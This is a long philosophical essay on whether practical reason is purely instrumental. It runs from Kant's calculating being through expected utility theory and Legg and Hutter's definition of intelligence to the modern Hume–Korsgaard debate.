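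By adding "so far as we can see", Kant claims only that we cannot infer moral awareness from the power to reason, however great it is. He does not say that a highly rational being without moral awareness exists, or prove that one could. His claim is close to Hume's objection that Clarke could not prove a connection between knowing what is right and willing it in every rational mind. It also anticipates Bostrom's suggestion that a very intelligent agent might lack some faculty that full rationality requires.

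The calculating being in the note is not human. Kant says that all three predispositions belong to the possibility of human nature and that nobody can root them out, so the burglar could not excuse herself by saying that she has only the first two.

Another note in the same book explains how the burglar differs from the calculating being. Kant writes *a* for moral goodness. If the moral law were not a motive in us, a lack of goodness would be a mere absence, written 0. Because the law is a motive in us, we can fail to follow it only if something opposes it, so the result is evil, or −*a*. The calculating being is therefore at 0 and the burglar at −*a*. The devils are probably at −*a* too, because Kant says they have evil intentions. If he was using "evil" strictly, they are aware of the moral law and resist it, so they are not examples of the calculating being.

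The note is hard to reconcile with the *Critique of Practical Reason*. There Kant says that the moral law holds for all rational beings that have a will, which he defines as a power to act according to the conception of rules. He says that such beings can act on principles, and "consequently" on principles that reason supplies independently of experience. A being that works out the best means and acts accordingly also seems to act on rules, but in the note Kant denies that we can infer from this that it could act on the moral law. He may have changed his mind, or he may have had a lesser kind of reason in mind.

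### Whether choosing ends already involves morality

Some of Kant's defenders think the note is a mistake. In *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'* (2013), Samuel Kahn reconstructs their argument from Allen Wood's work and finds similar reasoning in Korsgaard.

1. To set ends and organize them, a being must compare their value.
2. To compare their value, it must be aware of standards of value.
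3. Morality is the foundation of all such standards.
4. So any being that can set and organize ends can recognize moral reasons and respond to them.

If this is right, the most rational being in the world would have to be aware of morality, because it would use moral standards whenever it chose between two goals. But step 3 assumes a good deal of Kant's ethics, and a follower of Hume would reject it. The burglar can prefer silver to pewter because silver sells for more. The being in the note also compares its motives only by their total amount, and Kant thought Wolff was wrong to describe all human motivation this way. Such a comparison needs a common measure, but that measure need not be moral.

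Samuel Kahn defends the note differently, arguing that "humanity" in this book means purely instrumental reason rather than the power to set ends, as it does in some of Kant's other works. The calculating being gets its ends from desire and chooses only the means. It therefore has no will in Kant's sense, and the argument from freedom does not apply to it. On this reading, Kant is also reminding us that it is logically possible that we are such beings ourselves, although we cannot rationally believe it.

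This fits Kant's statement that reason in the second predisposition serves other motives. It fits less well with his definition of a will in the *Critique*, since the calculating being appears to act on rules about means. Samuel Kahn could answer that desire moves the being and the rules only guide it. His reading of the note seems better, but it leaves Kant with two conceptions of a rational agent, only one of which includes morality.

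Korsgaard tries to close this gap with an argument about means. *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (2012) explains her view that willing an end gives me a reason to take the means only if I treat my own will as having authority over me. This requires that I be able to give myself laws, which is the autonomy from which Kant derives morality. On this view, even a Mafioso planning a murder, an example the paper takes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, relies on a capacity that commits him to willing his maxim as a universal law. He could not will that everyone kill in this way, so he would have to give up the plan.

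The paper replies that Kant calls the principle about willing the means analytic, but the categorical imperative synthetic. If the concept of willing an end contained the moral law, we could find the law by analysing that concept alone, and Kant says we cannot. This is a strong objection to Korsgaard's argument as an interpretation of Kant. Even apart from what Kant thought, the argument is incomplete, because the Mafioso might treat his decision as binding on himself without supposing that it must be a law for anyone else.

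Kant accepts the separability claim for human beings, whose skill can serve ends they know to be wrong. He thinks that, as far as we can see, it also holds for the calculating being, which does not know that any end is wrong. The motivation claim is true of that being because the being needs motives that come from desire. Kant denies that the motivation claim is true of us, since he thinks reason can determine the will "not as the servant of the inclination". A Humean may suspect that respect for the moral law is only another desire. Kant would answer that reason produces this respect and does not depend on a feeling we already had.

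The ends claim holds for the calculating being in a limited way, because its reason has no standard for criticizing the end its desires determine. The means-only claim also fits it, provided that the greatest satisfaction of its desires counts as an end it already has. But Kant would not accept either claim about practical reason in general, because he thought the calculating being has only part of the practical reason that human beings have.

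A defender of a tighter link between rationality and morality might therefore say that such a being is not the most rational one in the world. Kant could agree that it lacks something important without withdrawing the note, because it would be just as skilled at reaching its ends. The defender would need to show that a being could not become so skilled without coming to question its ends. Kant's remark that no amount of reasoning could have produced the moral law suggests that he did not think skill alone would lead to such questioning.

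## From means-end reason to expected utility and machine intelligence

Kant's calculating being works out the greatest sum of its motives and the means to achieve it. Mathematicians had already begun to study similar sums in gambling. By the middle of the twentieth century economists had a general formula for choosing means under uncertainty, and in 2007 two computer scientists used a related formula to define intelligence. Most of these writers wanted to classify or measure behaviour rather than defend a thesis about practical reason, and a definition applies to far more cases if it doesn't specify the ends.

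### Weber's purposive action

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) wanted to understand what people do, not to tell them what reason requires. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death, he calls an action purposively rational if the agent uses her expectations about things and other people as means to ends she has calculated. An action is value-rational if she does it because she believes it is right, beautiful or a religious duty, whatever comes of it. A burglar who finds out when the owners go to church is acting in a purposively rational way. A captain who goes down with his ship for honour, knowing this will save nobody, is acting in a value-rational way.

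Weber counts both kinds of action as rational, so he does not define rationality as fitting means to ends. But he adds that the more absolute a value is for someone, the less rational her action looks from the purposive standpoint, because she pays less attention to the consequences. He also says that an agent with competing ends may take them as given wants and rank them by urgency, as in the economists' theory of marginal utility. Weber does not mention Hobbes or Hume in these definitions, and his view only partly resembles Hume's, since Hume would not have called any action rational.

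### Measuring what people want

In 1738, a year before the first books of Hume's *Treatise* appeared, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed a new way to value gambles. As Zappia (2026) explains in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*, the usual method was to take the average winnings, and Bernoulli instead took their average utility. He imagined a poor man whose lottery ticket had an equal chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average is 10,000, but Bernoulli did not think the man foolish to sell the ticket for 9,000, since the first few thousand ducats would change his life much more than the rest.

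The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey went further in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He assumed that we act in the way we think most likely to get us what we want, and showed how to infer the strength of someone's desires and beliefs from her choices. Suppose the burglar's choices show that she values a successful robbery at 100, prison at 0 and an evening at home at 70. If she has no preference between staying at home and attempting the robbery, she must believe to degree 0.7 that she will succeed. Ramsey derived the values themselves from bets on something that the person thinks is equally likely to be true or false, and does not care about for its own sake.

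Ramsey says he uses "good" and "bad" only for what a person desires or dislikes, not in an ethical sense. Hobbes had defined the words in nearly the same way, but this seems to be only a resemblance. Ramsey discusses Hume in the essay, but on induction, not the passions.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They wanted "an exact description" of how an individual tries to obtain the most utility. They studied preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* stresses that constructing a utility function this way requires assumptions about a person's preferences. Textbooks now usually list four such assumptions.

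- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to the same lottery with B in A's place.

If her preferences meet these conditions, we can give every outcome a number such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* notes that the result is formally identical to Bernoulli's hypothesis but has a somewhat different interpretation. Bernoulli explained the poor man's choice by how much the money was worth to him. For von Neumann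 and Morgenstern, the utilities summarise preferences the person already has. Those preferences need not be selfish, so someone who cares only about other people can have a utility function too.

### One calculation for two ends

The standard formula for the expected utility of an action is:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*|*a*) · *u*(*s*)

Here *a* is the action and *s* is one of its possible outcomes. The term *p*(*s*|*a*) is the probability the agent assigns to *s* happening if she does *a*, and *u*(*s*) is the utility of *s* to her. She multiplies the two for each outcome and adds up the results, which is what the sign Σ means. According to the theory, she should choose an action with the highest total.

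Kant thought that a physician's precepts for curing and a poisoner's for killing were of equal worth as precepts. The formula makes his comparison exact. Suppose the two agree about what each of two doses of a drug will do to a patient. The physician assigns a utility of 1 to a cure, 0 to no change and −1 to death. The poisoner swaps the values of cure and death.

| | Chance of cure | Chance of no change | Chance of death | Expected utility for the physician | Expected utility for the poisoner |
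|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| Dose B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | −0.93 | 0.93 |

For dose A, the physician calculates 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.89. The poisoner uses the same probabilities and procedure but swaps the values 1 and −1, and gets −0.89. Both calculations are correct, and they lead the physician to give dose A and the poisoner to give dose B.

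Unlike Kant's principle about indispensable means, the formula lets the physician rank two doses that might both fail and decide when to do nothing. If the patient has only a cold, the physician might assign a utility of 0.99 to no change. Dose A then has an expected utility of about 0.98, so leaving the patient alone is better than running a 1% risk of killing him.

The example does not prove that intelligence can serve any end, because it assumes that beliefs and utilities can vary separately. Clarke would have said that the poisoner cannot know everything the physician knows, since a man who fully understood what he was doing to his victim would see that it was unfit. The formula can represent that kind of knowledge only as a change in the utilities, and the mathematics does not determine whether such a change would occur.

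### Where the theory departs from Hume

Expected utility theory leaves final ends to the agent, as Hume did, but unlike Hume it rules out circular preferences. Suppose the burglar prefers the silver to the paintings, the paintings to the clock, and the clock to the silver. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because the utility of the silver would have to be greater than itself. A dealer could also exploit her. If she has the clock, she will pay a little to exchange it for the paintings, a little more to exchange those for the silver, and more again to get the clock back, which leaves her with the same clock and less money.

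Many decision theorists take this as evidence that circular preferences are irrational. Hume would not, as long as she knew what she was doing at every exchange.

The theory conflicts less directly with Hume's remark about preferring one's acknowledged lesser good. If "good" means a person's own lasting interest, the theory allows the preference. A man who cares more about tonight's drink than about his health has a higher utility for the drink. But if "good" means whatever a person ranks higher, all things considered, then someone who prefers the lesser good is choosing against his own ranking, which decision theorists call irrational and Hume does not.

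Scholars disagree about how much of the modern theory Hume would have accepted. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes a utility-maximising model in which we act rationally if we reason successfully about how to realise our final ends, but reason cannot determine whether those ends are rational. It attributes the first statement of this model to Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, and the first detailed justification to Hume. Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, argues instead that Hume did not think actions could be rational at all. On this reading, desires are basic psychological forces without propositional content, so the consistency standards for propositions do not apply to them. Sugden thinks this is a complete theory of action that fits well with the findings of behavioural economists.

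Sugden seems right about Hume's text, since the passages about ruin and the lesser good support only the claim that reason does not judge ends. Hobbes comes nearer to the formula in chapter 6 of *Leviathan*, where he says that when we deliberate we look along a chain of consequences and call the whole chain good if the good in it outweighs the evil. But he attaches no probabilities to the consequences, and he does not require the will to follow the best total.

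Requiring consistency may also give reason a larger role than it seems to. The burglar could defend her circular preferences by saying that a clock she takes instead of silver is a different outcome from a clock she gives up for paintings. If she may describe outcomes as finely as she likes, no preferences are ever inconsistent. To rule out her defence, someone has to judge that this difference is not worth caring about, which is a judgement about what it is reasonable to want. The philosopher John Broome has made this argument against moderate Humeans, who want to keep the axioms and leave everything else to desire.

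### Russell and Simon on what reason is for

The axioms do not imply that practical reason is limited to means. Someone could accept them and also hold, with Kant, that reason forbids poisoning. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell asserted the means-only claim in the preface to *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954). He writes that reason has a perfectly clear meaning, "the choice of the right means to an end that you wish to achieve", and that it has nothing to do with the choice of ends. A few lines later he adds the motivation claim, that desires, emotions and passions are the only possible causes of action and reason merely regulates them.

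Russell quotes Hume by name on reason being the slave of the passions, and fully agrees with him. His history is less reliable. Clarke and Kant wanted reason to dictate ends, yet Russell says that the writings of rationalists give no excuse for thinking that they want this. Perhaps he was thinking only of the freethinkers of his own time who called themselves rationalists.

The same book contains a theory of ethics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* calls his "Humean wobble". Russell defined good effects as those that lead people to approve of actions, and right actions as those likely to have the best effects. Statements about right and wrong would then be true or false in the same way as scientific ones. People could discover by reasoning that the poisoner acts wrongly, but this discovery would not move him unless he cared about it. Russell gave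 up the theory within weeks of publication and returned to his earlier view that calling something good expresses a wish that everyone should desire it. That view did not satisfy him either, because he could not believe that the only thing wrong with wanton cruelty was that he did not like it.

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics and helped found artificial intelligence, stated a similar view of reason in 1983. Smus, in *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*, quotes him as saying that reason is "wholly instrumental" and can at best tell us how to get where we want to go. Writers often quote Simon's description of reason as a "gun for hire", which can serve good goals or bad ones. In the epigraph to Spender's *Simon and Knight* (2024), Simon says that reason can operate only after it is given a set of "should's", or values, and a set of "is's", or facts. This closely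 resembles Hume's point about "is" and "ought", though the passage does not name him.

Simon suggested reading Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as if preparing to debate it, to show how little reasoning can do on its own. In the extract from IWP Books' *An Exercise for Sharpening One's Thinking* (2022), he says that most of us would dispute many of Hitler's "facts", above all his allegations about Jews and Marxists. This makes the book an imperfect example of reason in the service of evil, because even Hume would accept that a hatred based on false beliefs can be condemned by reason. The poisoner is a harder case because he has his facts right.

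Simon thought that reason serves only given ends, but he rejected expected utility as a description of people. He called it the Olympian model because it requires a well-defined utility function, a complete set of alternatives and a consistent set of probabilities for all future events, and human beings have none of these. They attend to one or a few problems at a time and have to think up the alternatives, and emotion often decides which problem gets their attention. One can therefore hold an instrumental view of reason without thinking that reason maximises anything.

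### Horkheimer's protest

The German philosopher Max Horkheimer, who had written about Machiavelli and Hobbes in 1930, attacked this view of reason in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), seven years before Russell's preface. He distinguished subjective reason, the search for adequate procedures "for purposes more or less taken for granted" (quoted in *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics*), from objective reason, which is reflection on the purposes themselves to determine what we ought to want. He thought that modern societies had kept subjective reason and lost objective reason. In his view, people could then give no rational grounds for saying that justice is better in itself than oppression, only that one or the other suits somebody's interests. He also criticized Weber for describing several kinds of rationality but none by which people could tell a better end from a worse one.

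Some economists have made the same protest. According to *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions*, Aristotle thought a fully rational person also chose the right ends, but since Hobbes and Hume rationality has meant only finding the best means to any end, "wise or unwise". This history is too simple. Hobbes did call reason reckoning, but he also thought it could discover a law against destroying oneself.

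A decision theorist can reply that the theory was never meant to judge ends. It identifies the dose that fits the poisoner's beliefs and desires without implying that he may give it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) supports this reply by separating two questions that people often confuse: what would make an agent's attitudes cohere, and what the agent has reason to do. In its example, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he must press a certain button to do it. If he intends to press it, his attitudes are coherent. Whether he ought to press it depends on whether reasons come from desires or from what is valuable independently of them, and decision theory is compatible with either answer.

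This reply works for von Neumann and Morgenstern but not for Russell, who said that reason has nothing to do with ends, a claim the decision theorist disowns. It also does not answer part of Horkheimer's complaint. He was describing a society in which experts on means have great authority and nobody has comparable authority on ends, and a theory can contribute to that without making any false claim. But Horkheimer needed to explain how objective reason would show that an end is mistaken, and without that explanation he is in the same position as Clarke.

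### Intelligence as success in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that could apply to humans, dogs and machines. They began with ten definitions by psychologists and other experts. One, from Robert Sternberg, describes intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, such as good grades or a career in basketball. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence has to do with success, that success implies a goal, and that the goal may vary. They therefore proposed this definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

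To turn the sentence into mathematics, they describe an agent that sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but a good agent will change its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is then:

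Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which corresponds to expected utility. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute *K* in every case.

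Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by expected rather than actual success. They imagine a man who offers you twenty banknotes one at a time and secretly plans to shoot you if you accept the thirteenth. Given what you know, accepting is still more intelligent, though a person too dim to notice the pattern might survive by luck. Hobbes relied on the same distinction when he told the Fool to judge an action by what the agent could foresee.

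They treat consciousness and understanding as relevant only if these measurably affect performance. By that test, awareness of the moral law would add to an agent's intelligence only if it brought in more reward, so Kant's calculating being could score very well without ever suspecting that such a law existed.

In the formula, however, the environment supplies the rewards, and with them the goal. The agent has no final end of its own, though the informal definition might suggest that it does. A machine determined to poison people would score badly in every environment that rewarded cures, however good it was at poisoning. A high-scoring agent is therefore more like Simon's gun for hire than like the poisoner. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interpreted the state of the environment and rewarded the agent accordingly. They built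 the goals into the environment because it was simpler.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats this definition as one of the main proposals. The definition makes the idea of an intelligent agent with a pointless goal intelligible, but only by stipulation, and it doesn't show whether anyone could build such an agent.

Legg and Hutter cite neither Hobbes nor Hume. They reached their 2007 definition through psychology and the theory of machine learning, and their paper gives no evidence that the older accounts of practical reason it resembles influenced it. Eleven years later, in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) set out that definition, turn to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and then mention, as a related idea, Hume's view that reason is the slave of passion. They also attribute to him the view that no passion can ever be rationally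 derived, which overlooks his concession that reason can prompt a passion.

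## The debate since 1972 on whether means-end reasoning can stand alone

Russell stated the means-only claim as if it were obvious, and quoted Hume in support. Philosophers have since disputed both the claim and its attribution to Hume. Several scholars think Hume denied that reason requires anything of our actions, even that we take suitable means. Christine Korsgaard argues that the claim undermines itself, because reason can require us to take the means to our ends only if it also commits us to some ends. Philippa Foot and Michael Smith had earlier defended parts of a broadly Humean view, Foot about morality and Smith about motivation.

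### Foot on morality and etiquette

Kant held that moral requirements apply to us whatever we want. Foot, in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971), replied that in one sense club rules do too. Someone who tells a man that he should take the early train has to withdraw the advice if the man has given up his journey. But a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room need not take this back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and would enjoy the scandal. The rule applies to the member whatever he wants, yet it may give him no reason to obey it, and nobody thinks it is a categorical imperative in Kant's sense.

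In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), Foot concluded that moral judgements have no better claim to be categorical imperatives than statements about etiquette do. In the earlier paper she had posed a dilemma for anyone who disagrees. If every rule that applies regardless of our desires gives us a reason to obey it, we could create reasons by making up silly rules. If such rules do not always give reasons, her opponents have to explain why moral rules always do. An amoral man could agree that stealing is morally wrong but care about that no more than most people care about how to answer a formal invitation correctly. Hauptli (2013), in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, explains that Foot traced the apparent special force of morality to the way people teach it.

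The dilemma works well against people who say that moral considerations simply do give reasons, but less well against Kant, who tried to explain the difference by deriving the moral law from the freedom of a rational will.

Kant also thought that people who acted only on hypothetical imperatives would do right only by luck. Foot answers that he assumed people always pursue their own pleasure unless they are acting from respect for the moral law. Someone who wants other people to be happy, for their sake, can be charitable without any categorical imperative. Foot admits that honesty is a harder case, but suggests that an honest man might care about the common good and also want to live openly with his neighbours. He needs the second desire because Hume's sensible knave could care about the common good and still cheat whenever it did no noticeable harm.

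Foot accepted something close to the ends claim, since she held that an amoral man makes no mistake of reason by not caring about others. She did not quite accept the means-only claim, because she allowed that a person's interests, as well as his desires, could give him reasons. She also did not rely on the motivation claim, and was willing to grant that a man might do something just because Kant had convinced him that reason required it.

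Foot later gave up this account of morality. In a passage that *Furthering Philippa Foot* quotes, she says that she had held "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action" and taken it for granted that reasons depend on desires.

### Smith on direction of fit

Smith defended the motivation claim in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987). He relied on the difference in direction of fit between belief and desire, which he explained by what the two states dispose people to do. If the burglar believes the window is open and then sees that it is shut, her belief tends to disappear. If she wants the window open and sees that it is shut, her desire tends to remain and disposes her to open it.

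1. Having a reason that motivates you involves having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world is supposed to fit.
3. A state that the world is supposed to fit is a desire.
4. So having a reason that motivates you involves having a desire.

One objection is that a single state might have both directions of fit. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, asks why a mental state could not both respond to the world and guide action, as emotions seem to. For example, someone's conviction that she must return a deposit might respond to evidence and also dispose her to return it. Smith's defender can reply that one of these features often occurs without the other. A depressed person may keep the conviction but lose all inclination to act on it, which suggests that the conviction and the inclination were separate states.

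This is a good reply, but Smith uses "desire" so broadly that his conclusion is modest. Even Kant's respect for the moral law would count as a desire if it disposed people to change the world. His argument also leaves open whether reasoning can produce new desires, so it does not support the ends claim.

Korsgaard had raised a related point in 1986, as *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason* (Mason 2005) recounts. She argued that even if nothing can be a reason for a person unless it could motivate her if she were rational, it does not follow that reason is confined to means, because a moral principle might motivate everyone who was fully rational. Anyone who remained unmoved would then be irrational to that extent. The British philosopher Bernard Williams accepted this, but replied that "there has to be an argument" for thinking that every rational deliberator is committed to morality.

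### Whether Hume was an instrumentalist

Philosophers often call the means-only claim "Humean". Millgram argues that the Hume of the *Treatise* rejected it, because he thought there was no such thing as practical reasoning. Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions is the conclusion of two arguments, and Millgram uses them to interpret it. The first is that neither mathematical nor empirical reasoning can produce an action or volition on its own. If valid, this argument shows that no reasoning is practical, including reasoning about means. The second is that a passion cannot be true or false, so reason cannot oppose it. Millgram adds that, for the same reason, reason cannot endorse a passion either, even a desire for the means to something one wants.

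Hume's image of reason as the slave of the passions fits this reading. If the means-only claim were true, a burglar who wanted the silver and knew she needed a ladder would be irrational if she kept her aim but refused to fetch the ladder. Reason would then govern her passions rather than serve them. Even when a desire rests on a false judgement, Hume says, calling it unreasonable is a "figurative and improper way of speaking".

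Millgram imagines a man who wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator, and feels no desire to fetch it. On Hume's view he has made no mistake, and neither has a man who still wants the persimmon after learning that it is unripe.

Some readers answer that Hume denied only that reason *alone* produces action, and they point out that reasoning about means also requires a desire. Millgram replies that this would make Hume's point trivial. If desires are premises of practical reasoning, Hume would be saying only that practical reasoning needs premises, as nearly all reasoning does. Millgram concludes that Hume must mean that the reasoning ends before a passion combines with its conclusion to produce an action.

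Both of Hume's arguments have premises that an opponent would reject. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning will say that it is a third kind of reasoning, alongside the mathematical and the empirical. Millgram thinks Hume overlooked this because of his theory of how thoughts get their content. Hume treats ideas as something like pictures, which represent things by resembling them. We cannot turn a picture of a landscape into a belief by writing "belief" across the sky, because it would then be a picture of a landscape with writing in the sky. So Hume distinguishes beliefs from memories and imaginings by how vivid they are, and a desire has no obvious place on that scale. This explains why the premises seemed natural to Hume, but it gives anyone who rejects his theory no reason to accept them.

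Jean Hampton reached a similar conclusion in the same year. According to Kong's *Hume and Practical Reason* (2013), Hampton held that on Hume's view a person who fails to pursue his own ends "violates no rational standards of action". She thought Hume understood, as his modern followers do not, that even a requirement to take the means has a kind of authority over us that is hard to find in a world of only natural facts. Korsgaard added that a rational agent must be guided by the thought that an action is necessary, while Hume recognized only causal necessity. He can say that a desire causes the burglar to fetch the ladder, but not that she fetches it because reason requires her to.

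Elizabeth Radcliffe defends the more familiar reading. Mason describes her example of a person deciding whether to talk about her success in front of a friend.

1. Cruelty is vicious, so I ought to avoid it.
2. In this case, avoiding cruelty means not talking about my success.
3. So I ought not to talk about my success.

The first belief comes from a moral feeling and the second from reason. Radcliffe thinks this counts as practical reasoning because the conclusion can affect what the agent does. If she boasts anyway, she is less than virtuous but not irrational. Radcliffe objects that the sceptical readers assume a Kantian standard when they insist that every failure of practical reasoning is a failure of rationality.

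Other scholars, including David Phillips and Rachel Cohon, also reject the sceptical reading. Kong goes further than Radcliffe and attributes to Hume a practical reason that is not merely instrumental. On this account, people use reason to put shared values into words and to form a settled character, rather than to work out which actions a universal procedure permits. Mason similarly distinguishes theories of what gives people reasons to act from theories of what makes someone's practical thinking virtuous, and thinks the second kind is more promising for followers of Hume. This suits Hume, who says much more about good character than about rules for choosing.

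Part of this disagreement is about what to call practical reason. Radcliffe concedes that, on her own reading, the boaster violates no requirement of reason. This is enough to show that Hume, as she reads him, did not hold the means-only claim. Hume described how people reason about means, but he did not say in the *Treatise* that reason requires them to act on the result. Millgram deliberately leaves the second *Enquiry* aside, and thinks Hume may have changed his mind.

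### Korsgaard's argument that the claim undermines itself

Korsgaard (2008) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, that a requirement to take the means to our ends cannot be the only requirement of practical reason. If Hume rejected the claim that it is the only one, he may have had good reason to.

1. A principle can tell people what they ought to do only if they could violate it.
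2. If reason requires nothing about ends, then to call something a person's end is not to say that she has a reason to pursue it. It says at most that she is going to pursue it.
3. If someone does not take what she believes to be the necessary means, then she is not going to pursue the end, so it is not her end after all.
4. So nobody could violate a requirement to take the means to her ends, and it would not be a genuine requirement.
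5. So if reason does require us to take the means, there must also be norms that commit us to ends.

Suppose a burglar plans to rob an upstairs room but leaves her ladder at home and spends the evening in the pub. If her end is whatever she actually pursues, her end that evening was to drink, and she took effective means to it. People can still make mistakes on this view, but Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, distinguishes mistakes from irrationality. A woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, is wrong about what is in the glass, but her action makes sense given what she believes.

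Some philosophers would reply that people naturally take the means to their ends, so they don't need a requirement to do so. Korsgaard answers that "you ought to see a dentist" would then be only a prediction of what you would want to do if you understood the state of your teeth. We might also predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticized, but nobody would infer that reason requires them to.

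The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that he must escape through the open window. He sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He is plainly irrational, though he has no false beliefs. A theory on which he never intended to live changes the example and so doesn't explain it.

The instrumentalist's best reply is to reject step 3. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige defines the doctrine as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot, and says that its merit depends on what we count as a person's ends. A person's ends need not be whatever she goes on to do. If the burglar has bought a ladder, hired a van and turned down other work, and curses herself the next morning, then robbing the room was probably her end all along. We can accept this without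 claiming that she had any reason to rob it.

Korsgaard can ask why the burglar's plan should have had any authority over the burglar's wish for a drink. If the plan was only another psychological state, and the wish was stronger, it is not obvious that the burglar went wrong. Korsgaard answers that willing an end means giving oneself a law, so a person who neglects the means fails to live up to her own commitment. This explains what the burglar did wrong, but a norm of standing by one's decisions does not select particular ends. It applies to a decision to commit robbery as much as to any other. Korsgaard also thinks that people who commit themselves to an end must regard it as good in some way. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees that choosing differs from desiring. But people sometimes choose an end in which they see nothing good, and they can still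 pursue it competently or badly.

In a second argument, Korsgaard says that a person who always let timidity, idleness or depression divert her from her ends would never really will anything. Only her desires would be active, and she would not exist as an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gives people a reason to avoid constant failure but not a reason to take the means on every occasion, since the burglar could forget her ladder tonight and still be an agent.

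Neither argument settles which ends reason requires. Korsgaard's most recent work on the foundations of morality in Kant is *How We Can Be Free*, which a journal accepted in February 2025. It combines elements of two Kantian arguments for the moral law. If the combined argument succeeds, it could supply the required ends that the 1997 argument needs, but it would have to overcome the difficulties in Kant's own derivation of morality from freedom.

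### Doing without the requirement

Stephen Finlay accepts that we must be able to violate a genuine requirement, but draws the opposite conclusion from Korsgaard's. He thinks that all our reasons for action are instrumental, but that no norm requires us to take the means to our ends, because we cannot help intending those means. Suppose I intend to spot a kitten in a dark room and believe that I must turn on the light to do it. According to Finlay, I already intend to do whatever is necessary, and given my belief, that intention is an intention to turn on the light.

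A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that my intention leads me to the light switch only if I combine it with my belief. The norm requires this inference, and I might fail to make it. This seems right, and Broome's man on the windowsill is an extreme case of the same failure. The reviewer also doubts that a requirement is genuine only if people can violate it. If that doubt is correct, Korsgaard's argument fails at its first step.

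Others keep the requirement but give it a more modest basis. *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* traces the authority of hypothetical imperatives to standards of sound theoretical knowledge and practical efficiency, whereas Korsgaard traces it to self-legislation. A burglar who brings too short a ladder has misjudged the height of the window, and one who makes three trips when one would do has been inefficient. We can criticize both without approving of burglary. The paper also argues that merging hypothetical and categorical imperatives would weaken morality, which needs an independent standpoint for criticizing skilful choices.

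This account explains well what is wrong with bad means, but it is less clear why a burglar who knows the most efficient method ought to use it. Joseph Raz suggests that if she fails to use it, this may show only that she is not functioning well, as blurred vision shows that something is wrong with her eyes. She could then be functioning badly as an agent without having any reason to do better at burglary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who notice such a failure in themselves feel pressure to change something, and that a report on how well they are functioning might not explain this pressure.

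James Dreier offers a more ambitious defence of instrumental reason, based on a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. In Carroll's dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a further premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion must be. The tortoise accepts this premise, and every other one Achilles adds, but still refuses the conclusion. Dreier imagines someone who similarly has ends but does not take the means to them. Giving her the further end of taking the means to her ends would not help, because she would not take the means to that end either. We cannot give reasons to such a person, so Dreier concludes that instrumental reasons are the only ultimate ones.

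The puzzle shows that people need some ability to reason from ends to means, and that they cannot get it just by adopting another end. But Dreier's conclusion does not follow, because an ability may be necessary for responding to any reason without being the source of every reason. People must be able to draw inferences to do physics, for example, but they cannot learn from that ability alone what matter is made of.

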